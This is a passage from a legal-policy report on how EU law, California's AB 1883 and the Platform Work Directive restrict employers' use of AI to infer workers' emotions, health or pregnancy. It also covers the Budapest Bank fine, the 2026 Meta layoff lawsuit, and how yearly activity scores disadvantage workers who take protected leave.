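The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The legislators had a defined term available and chose other words, and a manager has just as much power over a worker when the software analyzes messages instead of faces. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. In C-184/20, the court went beyond the GDPR's literal wording to give people more protection. Here the literal reading is already the more protective one, and the recital gives the court a reason to narrow it.

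The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it does not require that the data can identify someone uniquely. Typing rhythm, gait, voice, eye movements and heartbeat can therefore count, even if the employer already knows whose they are.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to be legal, but the European Commission treats it as banned. If the Commission is right, the ban would cover using a camera to infer from workers' faces that they intend to resign. HP's and IBM's resignation scores would fall outside the ban either way, because they were based on personnel records instead of biometric data.

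### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission gives many examples, and the table pairs some of those that come closest to each other.

| Banned | Not banned |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from how a worker types | Inferring emotions from what someone has written |
| Concluding from a frown that an employee is unhappy with customers | Counting how often a news presenter smiles at the camera |
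| Measuring employees' anxiety or boredom | Detecting that a driver or pilot is tired |
| Tracking the anger of call-center staff by voice | Tracking the anger of their customers by voice |
| Using supermarket cameras to see whether staff are happy | Using the cameras to spot a customer about to commit a robbery, if they do not track staff |
| Monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Giving a call-center worker feedback on her own emotions for training, if it cannot affect her job |

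The Commission also lists emotion recognition during recruitment and probation as banned, and gives no matching example of a permitted use. Its example of permitted text analysis is about the tone of an article, not a worker's messages, but it says more generally that the ban does not cover inferences made without biometric data.

The smile example distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Under this distinction, Burger King's headset chatbot, which counts how often cashiers say "please", would be permitted unless it also used their voices to judge whether they were happy. WeWork's prototype, which estimated moods from faces, would be banned. So would Imentiv AI's service if an EU employer used it to read the emotions of job candidates.

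The distinction between customers and staff is harder to maintain because a camera or microphone often records both. The Commission accepts that a system used to detect aggressive behavior at a football stadium will also screen the security guards. It treats such a system as outside the ban because its main aim is not to assess the guards, though the operator must limit the screening of staff and ensure it does not harm them. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the Court of Justice held in the Meta case that a company's aim does not determine whether it is processing sensitive data.

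### Medical and safety reasons

The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. For therapeutic uses, the European Commission requires a medical device with a CE mark, which declares that a product complies with EU rules. It accepts software that assists autistic employees, for example by helping them understand colleagues' emotions. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, so a shop could not monitor its cashiers for nervousness to catch thieves. Even with a valid reason, the employer must show an explicit need and check whether a less intrusive method would work. It must also limit how long the system runs and whom it covers, and it may not use the data for anything else.

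The exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress, motivation or job satisfaction, even if the employer wants to improve workers' well-being. An employer may measure stress only where it poses a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machinery or chemicals. The Australian mine's headbands would not need an exception if they detected only fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state and not an emotion.

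It is not entirely clear how the ban applies to depression. The Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. But it also says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain banned. An employer that screened its staff with the voice tool tested by Mazur and colleagues would clearly break the rule under the second statement, but could cite the first to argue that the rule does not apply.

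The ban may also cover tools that some workers would welcome, such as one that estimates a worker's stress on her own device and shows the result only to her. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts a smartwatch that tells its wearer her mood as emotion recognition, even if only she sees the result. The ban should not apply if she buys the watch for herself, but an employer who hands out such watches may break the law, because the 2025 guidelines reject workplace devices for measuring anxiety. The employer could argue that the Commission tolerates private feedback for training, but a watch for general well-being is not obviously a training tool.

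### The Budapest Bank case

Three years before the ban took effect, Hungary's data protection regulator ruled on Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyze emotions in customer service calls. The bank recorded all of these calls, and every night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional states. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

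The regulator had come across the system during another case. Its summary, published by the EDPB (the board of EU data protection regulators) as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says the bank gave customers no information about the analysis and no way to object to it. The bank's own impact assessment had found a high risk to people's rights, but the bank had not put its safeguards into practice. On February 8, 2022, the regulator found serious breaches of the GDPR. It ordered the bank to stop analyzing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000). A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

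The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work, as the law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. For this use, the regulator held that the bank should process only the employee data it needed and properly inform employees, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). A separate CMS guide lists the fine as the highest in Hungary for breaking the GDPR.

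The current ban would probably apply to only a small part of this system. The regulator's summary mentions only the customers' emotions, while CMS refers to the emotional state of "the speaker", a term that could include the employee. The table therefore treats the two ways of rating staff separately.

| Function | Would the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching calls for keywords | No | Finding a word does not infer an emotion |
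| Estimating customers' anger from their voices | No | The ban protects people at work, not customers |
| Rating staff by the emotions in their own voices | Yes | It infers workers' emotions from biometric data |
| Rating staff by how angry their customers sounded | Probably not | The emotion belongs to the customer |

Under the last method, a worker could lose a bonus because she happened to take the angriest calls, even though the software never inferred anything about her mood. The ban also would not cover the ranking of customers, which was central to the case. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR and with the AI Act's duty to disclose emotion recognition. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026.

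### Text, health and other gaps

The main objection to the Commission's reading is that it makes the law depend on the type of data and not on what the employer learns. A manager may not use a webcam to find out whether a worker is miserable, but the ban would not stop the manager from asking a language model to read six months of the worker's messages for the same purpose. The doubts about the science also apply to text, since it is unclear how well a model can judge mood from office messages. Reading messages may also be easier for an employer because it already stores them and would not need to install a camera.

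Transcription could put more emotion inference outside the ban. Suppose call-center software transcribes an employee's speech and infers her mood only from the words. Her employer could argue that the inference uses no biometric data. A regulator might reply that the system as a whole takes her voice as input. The Commission's guidelines do not include this example.

The ban does not cover health, pregnancy or disability. Article 5(1)(g) bans the use of biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or other beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, but not by health. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, software that looks for early signs of disease in the way patients walk is high-risk, meaning it is legal under certain conditions. Software that guessed from an employee's walk that she was pregnant would presumably be treated the same way. The assistant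 in the finance department used a calendar, messages and searches, so neither ban would apply to it.

Legislators did not close these gaps when they amended the Act in 2026. The bans they added cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

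There is a case for keeping the emotion ban narrow. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that the Commission interprets the Act's bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest penalties and interfere most with other people's freedoms. A ban on every inference of emotion from text, taken literally, could also make most language models illegal in offices. A chatbot that apologizes to a frustrated worker has inferred her frustration from her words, and an email assistant that warns her that a draft sounds angry has done something similar.

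The ban is narrow, but the Act lets EU countries adopt laws that protect workers better, and unions can negotiate stricter terms. The GDPR's limits on processing health data also still apply when an employer searches messages for signs of depression.

These are good reasons not to ban every system that can detect a mood in text, but weaker reasons to allow software meant to report workers' moods to their managers. A law could ban that use without affecting the chatbot or the email assistant.

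### What the high-risk rules add

Many of the systems that the ban misses fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI. These systems are legal if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. In employment, the category covers systems intended for:

- recruiting and selecting people
- decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of someone's work
- allocating tasks based on behavior or personal traits
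- monitoring or evaluating performance and behavior

If a system falls under both the ban and these rules, the ban prevails.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed those for employment to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and is separate from the Digital Omnibus on data law, which is still under negotiation. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that the first one appeared only in October 2026. According to Mills, the Commission expects compliance to cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

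McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on these rules on May 19, 2026, and consulted on them until June 23. The employment chapter has no example of a system that predicts resignations, but the Commission counts risk profiling of employees and patterns of interaction with colleagues as monitoring of behavior. Adding a human decision-maker does not change a system's classification. A score that managers use when deciding on promotions would therefore probably be high-risk. The Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system. HP's staff did not know about its Flight Risk scores. Under this rule, HP could still use such a system but would have to tell them first.

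The assistant in the finance department is harder to classify. Whether it is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider has defined. If the provider sells it for managing calendars and email, it may not be high-risk, even if a manager uses it to choose project leaders. If the provider advertises it for assigning work, the high-risk rules could apply, because the Commission recognizes that visible or complex assignments can lead to promotion.

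Even then, the vendor might argue that the assistant selects people only by availability. The Commission's draft excludes systems that allocate tasks according to the availability workers enter in scheduling tools. The woman entered her busy mornings but no autumn leave. Her manager could not tell from the list of names whether the assistant had passed her over because of those mornings, which are part of her stated availability, or because of an inferred pregnancy, which is a personal trait.

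### Enforcement so far

The regulators, law firms and research services cited here report no fines under Article 5(1)(f). Their most recent accounts date from October 2026. The Independent reported that EU countries had until August 2, 2025, to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act. European Parliament Research lists difficulties in setting up national oversight among the reasons for the 2026 amendment. It gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for enforcing the rules then in force.

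Even a well-staffed authority may have difficulty detecting violations. Workers can see a camera on a desk, but they have no way to notice software that analyzes the voices in recorded calls. The Hungarian regulator learned of Budapest Bank's system only because it was already looking into something else.

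## Laws that reach beyond biometric data: California and platform work

The European Commission interprets the EU ban on emotion recognition as covering only biometric data, which would still let an employer use software to judge a worker's mood from her messages. Two newer laws also cover other data. A California statute bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions from any kind of data. An EU directive bans companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms from inferring workers' emotions, health or disability.

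### What California's AB 1883 bans

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026, and it became Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan wrote the bill, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The final votes were 28 to 9 in the Senate and 56 to 8 in the Assembly, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

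Section 1581 forbids employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data. Neural data means measurements of activity in the brain or other nerves. It does not include inferences about that activity from other information.

The law defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, communications or behavior other than through direct observation by a person. Public employers complained that this definition covers Slack and Microsoft Teams, and it would presumably also cover an assistant that reads messages and calendars. The law applies to private companies, state and local government, and labor contractors. It does not define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether stress or burnout qualifies.

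The drafting history suggests that the ban covers text. The March version defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026). Bryan deleted that definition on April 13. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) describes the change as a move toward "largely technology neutral language." An employer could reply that supporters' examples of emotion recognition all involved faces, voices or bodies, but the law's wording counts against that argument.

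Another amendment narrowed the ban. In July the bill prohibited AI tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which could have covered almost any language model. Since August 21 it has prohibited only the use of a tool to infer emotions. An employer may therefore give its staff a chatbot that could judge their moods, but a manager who asks the chatbot which team members seem unhappy would probably break the law. Software that warns a worker that her draft email sounds angry is harder to classify, because the law has no exception for results that only the worker sees.

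The ban also refers to "an individual's" emotions rather than the employee's, so it might cover software that rates staff by how angry their customers sound, which the EU ban probably does not cover. A court could decide that such software uses AI "on employees" to recognize an individual's emotions.

### The unclear safety clause

Under the law, an employer may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers and journalists have read this differently. Barnes & Thornburg, in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026), reads it as permitting safety tools only if they fall outside the ban, while HR Dive reports that the law would permit "such tools to ensure safety".

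The difference matters for headbands that track brainwaves, like those at the Australian mine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one such product, SmartCap, which detects fatigue and gives the customer ownership of the data. SmartCap collects neural data, so a California mine could use it only if safety is a true exception.

HR Dive's reading has more support. The April version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to make inferences from emotions or neural data, among other things. Bryan removed that condition in July, and the Legislature's official summary then listed safety as an exemption. Barnes & Thornburg's reading would also make the mention of safety redundant, because the law already permits any tool outside the ban. But the official summary stopped mentioning safety on August 13, so the Legislature's intention is uncertain. If safety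 is an exception, it is a broad one, because the clause does not require serious danger or a check for less intrusive methods. An employer could argue that monitoring everyone's stress prevents accidents.

A separate exemption covers developing aircraft for US airspace and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. It applies only if the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

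### Penalties and enforcement

The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, which carries a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. They can also ask a court for punitive damages, attorney's fees and an order to stop the monitoring.

Barnes & Thornburg warns that penalties could add up if courts count violations by employee, use or incident. An employer that used a mood detector on 300 call-center agents might face a maximum penalty of $500 if that counts as one violation, or $150,000 if each agent counts separately. The March version set the penalty "per employee for each violation", but Bryan later deleted "per employee", which gives employers an argument for the lower figure.

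Earlier versions also let workers sue. Bryan removed that right on August 13, although the final text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. According to a Senate analysis, another California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue for civil penalties under the Labor Code. AB 1883 is part of that code, so workers may still be able to sue.

The Labor Commissioner mostly handles unpaid wages and retaliation, and enforcing the new law will cost an estimated $2.6 million in the first year. The law does not require employers to tell workers which tools they use, so workers may not know there is anything to report. A separate bill, AB 1898, would have required 90 days' notice, but it stalled in an Assembly committee.

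### What the Legislature took out

The version that the Assembly passed in May went much further than the final law.

| | March version | May version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Banned from biometric and physical data | Banned from any data | Banned from any data if the tool uses AI |
| Inferring legally protected traits | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
| Inferring protected activity, such as union organizing | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
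| Facial recognition | Banned, except to unlock devices or secure areas | Banned for inferences used to fire or discipline | Not covered |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Workers' right to sue | Included | Included | Removed |

The protected traits included race, religion, disability, medical conditions, reproductive health decisions, sex (which includes pregnancy in California law), age, sexual orientation and veteran status. If the finance department were in California, the May version would have barred the employer from using the assistant to infer the woman's pregnancy, but the final law does not. Bryan's unsuccessful 2025 bill, AB 1221, was even more explicit, as its list of sensitive information included "health or reproductive status, history, or plan", according to Proskauer's *Somebody's Watching Me* (2025).

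Some descriptions of the law are out of date. In late August, a Senate analysis still quoted Bryan as saying the bill prohibited inferences about health and immigration status. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), last checked on October 2, shows the correct final text below a summary that includes the deleted bans.

The June version of another bill, SB 947, would have banned automated decision systems that infer sensitive information about workers or try to predict their behavior. The Assembly passed the bill on August 30, according to California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a previous version, which Marr (2026) calls the "No Robo Bosses Act" in *Punching In*.

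### The arguments over the wider bans

Like the EU's legislators, supporters argued that emotion recognition is unreliable and can lead to discrimination. They also objected to employers learning about feelings that workers had not chosen to share. Their main example was software from Verint, which monitored the tone of call-center workers for MetLife and Humana and reported to supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions for improvement.

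To support the ban on inferring protected activity, Bryan cited Whole Foods, which used predictive analytics to map stores at high risk of unionizing. Perceptyx, a company that analyzes employee surveys, said it could create a "union vulnerability index". AB 1883 as passed bans neither practice unless the employer also uses AI to infer emotions.

The campaign group Oakland Privacy argued more generally that California's consumer privacy law already gives many workers some control over their data, but that AB 1883 also covers public employers and smaller companies, which the existing law does not.

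Business groups replied that the wider bans would cover ordinary technology. For example, security cameras keep recording during a strike, and email servers store whatever employees write about organizing. Workers also volunteer their religion or veteran status in surveys, and some join video mentoring programs for neurodivergent staff. Local governments worried about the effect on ID badges, fraud investigations and responses to threats of violence.

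The camera objection was a good argument against the March version of the bill, which banned any tool that "identifies" workers engaged in protected activity. It was weaker after April, when the bill banned only inferences. Recording that a worker ticked "veteran" on a survey requires no inference, and neither does storing an email about a union. But some software both stores messages and analyzes them, so employers had reason to want a clearer distinction.

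The August wording could have drawn that line by banning the use of AI tools *for* inferring protected traits. Employers could have kept their cameras and email servers but would have been barred from asking an AI assistant which workers might be pregnant. Opponents also said that workers could already sue for discrimination, but that does not help a worker who never learns about the inference.

On emotions, opponents wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting, or inappropriate behavior toward customers. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the example of an AI security camera that can detect a person's unease. An employer does not violate the final law merely by owning such a camera, and if HR Dive's reading is right, an employer that uses it to prevent an attack could rely on the safety clause.

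### Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans many of the inferences that California's Legislature decided to leave alone. Article 7 forbids digital labor platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data relating to private conversations, including those with other platform workers and their representatives
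- collect data when the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict the exercise of fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively
- infer a person's disability, state of health (chronic disease and HIV status are named as examples), emotional or psychological state, race or ethnicity, migration status, politics, religion or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life
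- establish a person's identity by comparing biometric data with a database

The rule on emotions covers statements as well as inferences, so if a courier writes to the platform that she is depressed, its automated monitoring system may not process that statement. For disability, Article 7 bans processing data to infer one, which does not cover a disability the courier states herself. The article has no exception for safety or consent, and Mondaq's *The Gig Is Up* describes an express prohibition on relying on platform workers' consent to process their data.

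The phrase "to infer" makes the directive's reach uncertain. Suppose a courier stops accepting early shifts and heavy orders during pregnancy, and the platform's software starts offering her less work. If the software learned only that couriers who decline such work later become less available, the platform could argue that it never processed her data to infer anything about her health. The directive still makes such a system easier to investigate than California's law does. A platform must tell workers what data and main parameters its decision-making systems use and how much weight each parameter has, and workers can demand an explanation of a decision.

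Article 7 protects everyone who works through a digital labor platform, including self-employed people, from the start of recruitment. Such a platform provides a service at customers' request and at least partly online. The service must depend on organizing individuals' paid work with automated monitoring or decision-making, whether the work is done in person or online. The definition excludes services mainly for sharing assets, such as renting out homes, and would not normally cover an ordinary office employer. The woman in the finance department therefore has less specific protection against these inferences than a food courier does.

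EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and many seemed likely to miss the deadline. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft whose main provisions would start on January 1, 2027, a month late. In May, Germany was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though the GDPR still applies.

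### Five requests under both laws

The table assumes that the California law is in force, that a country has adopted Article 7 as written, and that safety is not the reason for the request. In the California column, a manager asks an AI tool to infer something about an employee. In the other column, a platform's automated system makes the same inference about someone who works through the platform.

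| Request | California's AB 1883 | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mood from messages | Probably banned | Banned |
| Mood from voice | Banned | Banned |
| Pregnancy from calendars | Not banned | Probably banned |
| Disability from activity logs | Not banned, but uncertain for depression | Banned |
| Resignation risk from email | Uncertain if the tool judges emotional tone, otherwise not banned | Uncertain, but banned if the emails are private conversations |

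Article 7 does not name pregnancy, but "state of health" probably includes it, just as health data under the GDPR includes it. It is unclear how California law would classify depression, which can be a disability and, arguably, also an emotional state.

California would allow a system to score how likely workers are to resign based on who writes to whom and how quickly they reply, because a plan to resign is not an emotion. A system that bases this prediction on an estimate of how unhappy a worker sounds may break the law by making that estimate.

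For platforms, the answer may depend on whether leaving a job counts as exercising a fundamental right. The examples in Article 7 all concern collective rights, but the list is not exhaustive, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation. If the emails are private, the platform cannot avoid the ban by ignoring their content, because Article 7 covers any personal data "in relation to" private conversations. That seems to include the senders, recipients and times that Gloor and colleagues used.

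## Activity scores and protected leave: the 2026 lawsuit against Meta

Laws in California and the EU ban some inferences about workers, but an activity score can put a pregnant or sick worker at a disadvantage without inferring anything about her. Software that counts keystrokes or finished tasks records nothing while she is on protected leave, which is medical, parental or family leave that an employer can't legally penalize her for taking. If her employer then ranks staff by those counts, she will be near the bottom. In a 2026 lawsuit, 26 Meta employees claim that the company selected them for layoffs this way. Meta denies the claim, and no court has ruled on it.

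### The complaint

On April 23, 2026, Meta told its staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, partly to offset its spending on AI (Bloomberg, *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs*, 2026). Twenty-six of the people selected for layoffs sued anonymously in a federal court in northern California on July 13. The lawsuit appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026).

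*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that all 26 employees had taken protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment for a disability. Eight were women who had taken maternity or other pregnancy-related leave, and four were men who had taken parental leave.

The complaint alleges that Meta used several internal systems to score, rank and select employees. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

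- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
- dashboards of how many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) each employee used, as a measure of how much they used AI
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews

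The workers' main argument is that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave, and that Meta did not correct for this. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated her absence as a gap instead of removing it from the measurement period. The main argument does not depend on any system having detected clues to a worker's health, although the "second brain" agents could hold as many such clues as an assistant's memory can.

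The complaint also includes one man's allegation, unrelated to software, that a manager warned him taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs.

### Meta's account

Meta said the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. In a sworn declaration to the court, Linh Doan, a director in Meta's personnel department, said business leaders selected employees for layoffs by documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan said that AI made none of the selections and that Meta selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Wiessner reports in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* that Meta also denied using employees' AI usage to select people for layoffs or to review their performance.

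If all of this is right, the claim that AI systems chose whom to dismiss fails, but it would still be unclear how Meta arrived at the performance ratings. If a rating drew on any total that leave had lowered, a manager who looked only at the rating could penalize an employee for taking leave without knowing they had taken it.

The number of plaintiffs is also weak evidence against Meta. The company had roughly 80,000 employees. If 4,000 of them had recently taken protected leave, a 10% cut that ignored leave would still have removed about 400 of those who took it. To show that people who took leave were more likely to be laid off, the plaintiffs would need the layoff rates for employees who took leave and for those who did not, and Meta holds that data.

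### Why the judge did not stop the layoffs

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta in private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge. They therefore asked the court only to keep them employed while arbitrators heard their claims. Wiessner explains that their agreements allow this request under a narrow exception for irreversible harm, which companies more often use to protect trade secrets.

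The workers first sought a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have paused the layoffs until the judge could consider a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. For either, a court considers whether the claims are likely to succeed, whether the person seeking the order faces irreparable harm, whose hardship would be greater, and what the public interest requires. In the federal courts of the western United States, someone who cannot show likely success can instead show "serious questions going to the merits," if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor and they also meet the irreparable harm and public interest requirements. An order in an unrelated case, *Miloedu, Inc. v. James et al* (2021, available on Justia), sets out this test.

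On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused the order, though he found that the workers had raised serious questions. That finding means their claims deserve investigation, not that they are probably true. The two sides' declarations conflicted sharply, and the workers had not yet been able to obtain Meta's records to test its account. Orrick wrote that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened," and because they had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, he had to accept it for the time being.

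The request failed mainly on irreparable harm. The workers cited the loss of their health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares, immigration status and any chance to reverse the layoffs. Orrick held that back pay or other compensation awarded by an arbitrator could later make up for all of these losses except immigration status (Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*). This approach is standard in employment cases and works for lost salary, but back pay cannot provide treatment that a worker went without because she had lost her insurance.

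Four of the plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored. Once dismissed, they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that this was likely to be irreparable harm and might justify an injunction, but that he needed more information. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them, but did not pause their layoffs in the meantime.

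At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get a preliminary injunction either, because the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win. He suggested that their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). No later developments, including a written ruling on the injunction, have been reported.

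An audit could settle much of the dispute, but the public might never see it because arbitration is confidential. Each worker must also bring a separate case. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but is not involved in this case, told Wiessner that even someone who proved that a system discriminated could not tell other employees. By contrast, job applicants who accuse the software company Workday of discriminatory screening can sue in open court because they never signed an arbitration agreement with it.

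### How a yearly total penalizes leave

The mechanism the workers describe is easy to reproduce, whether or not Meta used it. Suppose an employer ranks three people by the number of tasks they finished in a year of 240 working days, and one of them, Elena, was on leave for half of those days.

| Employee | Days worked | Tasks per day | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 240 | 10 | 2,400 |
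| Owen | 240 | 6 | 1,440 |
| Elena | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |

Elena works as fast as Marcus, but her total is half of his. It is also lower than Owen's, although he works 40% slower. If the company dismisses the person with the lowest total, it will dismiss Elena. Her total would be the same whether she had taken leave to have a baby, recover from surgery or care for her father.

The total is therefore a proxy for all three, even though no program has estimated the chance of any of them. It can also reveal her absence. If Owen is the slowest person in the company, anyone with a total below 1,440 must have been away for part of the year, so a manager can use the totals alone to identify people who took long leave.

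### What dividing by days worked misses

Dividing each total by the number of days worked puts the employees in the right order, with Elena and Marcus both scoring 10 and Owen scoring 6. Real leave is usually more complicated than in this example.

People often slow down before and after leave as they hand over projects and pick them up again. If Elena worked at half speed for 40 of her 120 days, she would finish 1,000 tasks and average 8.3 a day. She would rank below Marcus because of her leave, even though the formula excluded every day she was absent.

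Measures that rise over time cause a different problem. Suppose everyone's daily requests to an AI assistant climb steadily from 10 in January to 30 in December. Someone who works all year averages 20. If Elena matches her colleagues every day until her leave begins in July, she averages only 15. Comparing her with colleagues over the same days would fix this, but if she had been away from January to June instead, she would return with six months' less practice.

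A short record is also less reliable. If people's output varies randomly from day to day, an average over 20 days is about 3.5 times as noisy as one over 240 days. Workers with long absences are therefore more likely to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance, and an employer choosing whom to dismiss looks only at the bottom. A worker who was away for the whole period has no average.

Dividing an activity score by days worked does not help someone who takes leave a few hours at a time, such as one afternoon a week for treatment. The employer would have to divide by hours instead. Neither method helps a worker whose illness or pregnancy slows her down while she is at work. The employer may not have to lower its standards for her, but it may have to adjust the job so that she can meet them, and a formula cannot determine what adjustment she needs.

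### What US law says about such a score

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as firing Elena because she might have another baby. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others and is not necessary for the job. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

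A yearly activity total could have a disparate impact on women, who take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. Suppose a company has 500 women and 500 men, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men took long leave. The company dismisses the 100 people with the lowest totals, including all 50 who took leave. The other 50 dismissals fall evenly on everyone else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed after long leave | 40 | 10 |
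| Others dismissed | 24 | 26 |
| Total dismissed | 64 | 36 |
| Share dismissed | 12.8% | 7.2% |

The company would have to show that ranking people by yearly totals was job-related and necessary for the business. That would be difficult, because a daily average measures productivity better and would lead the company to dismiss fewer women. Even if the company succeeded, the women could win by showing that it had refused to adopt such an alternative.

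The Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC has dropped some of them. Ortutay and Olson reported that this was still the case in July 2026. The order cannot repeal a law that Congress passed, so workers can still bring these claims themselves, and several states have similar laws. But workers who do so have to pay for the statistical work that the agency might otherwise have done.

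The Family and Medical Leave Act applies more directly to the Meta workers' claim. It gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year, and federal regulations forbid employers from counting that leave as a negative factor in decisions such as promotion and dismissal. State law can protect longer absences, including all of Elena's if she gave birth in California. An employer may still lay off someone on leave if she would have lost her job without taking leave.

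In *Xin Liu v. Amway* (2003), the Ninth Circuit revived the case of a scientist who received a low evaluation from a supervisor and was then laid off while on leave. The court, whose rulings bind Judge Orrick, treated the employer's intent as largely irrelevant to this kind of claim. A Meta worker who could show that leave lowered her score, and that the score contributed to her dismissal, might therefore not need to prove that anyone meant to punish her or that women as a group fared worse.

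The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) can also apply, because leave may be an adjustment for a disability. EEOC guidance from 2002 describes a case much like Elena's, but without AI. After a saleswoman takes five months of leave, her company dismisses her under a rule that removes anyone whose annual sales fall too far below the median. The EEOC says this is unlawful, because the company should have assessed her productivity during the months she worked. The guidance is not binding.

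The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnancy and childbirth, and forbids them to punish workers for using those adjustments. The duty to adjust covers only "known" limitations, those that the worker or her representative has told the employer about. An AI system's guess that a worker is pregnant would therefore not entitle her to an adjustment, although it could still lead to her losing a project.

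### Whether an AI inference can be a medical examination

The ADA also bars employers from requiring a medical examination of an employee, or asking whether she has a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The law predates software that can estimate depression from a voice or diabetes from a calendar, so courts would have to decide whether such estimates count as medical examinations or disability inquiries.

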